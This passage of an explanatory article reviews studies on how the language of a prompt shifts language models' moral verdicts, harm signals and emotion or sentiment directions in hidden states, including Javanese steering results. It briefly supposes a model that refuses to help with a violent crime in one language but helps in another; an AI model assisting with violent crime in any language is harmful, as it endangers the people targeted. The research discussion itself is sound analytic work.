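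The reasoning language therefore seems to affect how harsh a model is overall, while the story language more strongly affects which people it condemns. The models mostly kept the same moral priorities in all four combinations but varied in how strictly they applied them. This resembles a harm score that shifts for every prompt in a language, but these results don't show that the two have the same cause.

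Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, and Li and colleagues compare this with bilingual people. The comparison is weak. Several of the models come from Chinese developers and handle Chinese well, so Chinese isn't clearly their weaker language. The study also covers only one pair of languages, so it can't show whether the leniency comes from using a weaker language or from something specific to Chinese. The largest human experiments also found almost no change in how harshly people judge wrongdoing in a second language.

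Other features of the test could explain part of the shift. The models' reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese, so they may have considered fewer objections. Li and colleagues also told models to think as native speakers, which could have prompted them to imitate a Chinese person's views. Telling the models to reason in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the shift but did not remove it.

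### Different values or weaker recognition?

A model that gives more weight to family duty in Hindi than in English may have learned this from Hindi text. It could recognise the harm equally well in both languages and still reach different verdicts. This explanation is less plausible when a model refuses to help with a violent crime in one language but not in another, because few communities approve of such crimes.

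The evidence that models adopt local values is mixed. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) measured how much weight models gave to moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. The models' answers in English differed from their answers in other languages, and the effect of language depended on the model. This is evidence against models applying one set of English norms in every language, but answers can vary without matching what local people think.

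*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with national surveys. The model rated how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages used in each country's survey. Its answers varied by language but matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

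Acts that people widely condemn can help separate weaker recognition of harm from different values. GPT-4o-mini rated tax cheating and bribery as almost never justifiable, with little difference between countries. If it recognised wrongdoing less well in some languages, it should have condemned these acts less in those languages. But this is an easy test, because the questions name the offence plainly. The model's ratings of political violence varied more between countries than people's own answers did, which different values alone don't easily explain.

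### Do emotion directions carry over?

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Researchers can look for either in a model's hidden states much as they look for harm.

Models represent emotion similarly across well-resourced languages. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) took neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions and found the direction of each emotion in the hidden states. They then compared these directions with those from human-written text. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, the average cosine similarity was 0.93 for English text and 0.94 for text in Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. Meta officially supports all of these languages in Llama 3.1, so the result may not extend to Hausa or Amharic.

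The strength of the emotion signal seems to depend partly on training text. Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, tested how easily probes could recover native speakers' ratings of emotion words. In Qwen3-8B, which learned from a lot of Chinese text, the ratings were about as easy to recover in Chinese as in French and Spanish. In Ministral 3, whose training emphasised European languages, they were harder to recover in Chinese.

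Valence was consistently easier to recover than arousal. This matters for the comparison with people, because pupil size and sweating mainly reflect arousal. A model could represent "murder" as equally unpleasant in two languages but represent its intensity less clearly in one.

A model can also be correct to treat words differently across languages. Ries and colleagues found that the English word "frustrated" was close to "angry" in all three models they tested, while the Spanish "frustrado" was closer to words for discouragement and distress. Earlier research found the same contrast in how people use these words.

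### The short Javanese direction

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) included languages with much less text. They calculated a sentiment direction the same way as a harm direction, but from very positive and very negative words instead of harmful and harmless prompts.

They measured separate directions for English, German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese in three small models. Javanese had the shortest direction in every model, although it pointed almost the same way as the English one:

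| Model | Length of the longest direction | Length in Javanese | Cosine between English and Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 24 | under 5 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3 4B | about 1,150 | under 200 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 4B | over 10,000 | about 2,000 | 0.983 |

The raw length of an emotion direction is hard to interpret without knowing how much the hidden states vary, so a shorter direction in Javanese is not necessarily like the weaker emotional response of a person reading a second language. For example, if positive and negative English words averaged 10 units apart along the direction, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group, the gap would be 2 standard deviations. If the Javanese averages were only 2 units apart but the standard deviation was 0.5, the gap would be 4 standard deviations. The Javanese direction would be a fifth as long but would separate the words better, with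 an AUROC of 0.998 compared with 0.92 in English.

Laurent and colleagues suggest that low-resource languages occupy a smaller region of the hidden-state space. If so, every direction in Javanese might be short, including one that separates animals from tools. Comparing the sentiment direction with a neutral one like this would show whether sentiment is unusually weak, much as psychologists subtract the response to neutral words. The smaller gap between harmful and harmless prompts in Sarvam-30B's Indian languages was also measured as a raw length, so it calls for the same caution.

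Splitting words into tokens could also distort the lengths. Laurent and colleagues represented each word by the average of its tokens' hidden states, and the hidden state of a text's first token often contains a few enormous values that have little to do with its meaning. Suppose one such value is 100 for the first token and 0 for the rest. A one-token word would average 100 and a two-token word 50, so if positive words usually had one token and negative words two, the direction would gain 50 units unrelated to sentiment. With four and five tokens, the averages would be 25 and 20, and the direction would gain only 5.

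It is unclear whether this happened, but Javanese text needed about 50% to 70% more tokens than English. In Llama, the sentiment direction also reached its full length by layer 1 and then hardly changed, which is surprisingly early for a model to represent what words mean. Ries and colleagues guarded against this kind of problem by subtracting the average hidden state and dividing each number by its standard deviation.

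A direction that is similar across languages can still affect a model's writing differently in each one. Laurent and colleagues added the English direction to Gemma's hidden states or subtracted it. The model then produced text with the intended sentiment in the right language 95.0% of the time for English, 54.6% for Hausa and 37.8% for Javanese. Llama succeeded only 4.7% of the time for Javanese, despite the cosine of 0.968. In many of the Javanese failures, the models switched to another language, so those failures don't show that the sentiment signal was weak.

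Even a properly scaled comparison of sentiment wouldn't measure harm, because a message about a parent's death is sad but harmless, and a cheerful message may ask for help with a robbery. Researchers could test how emotion and harm signals are connected by varying tone and harm separately in prompts and measuring both signals in each language. If harm scores fell in Javanese only when the emotion signal also fell, and strengthening that signal restored them, the models would resemble people much more closely.
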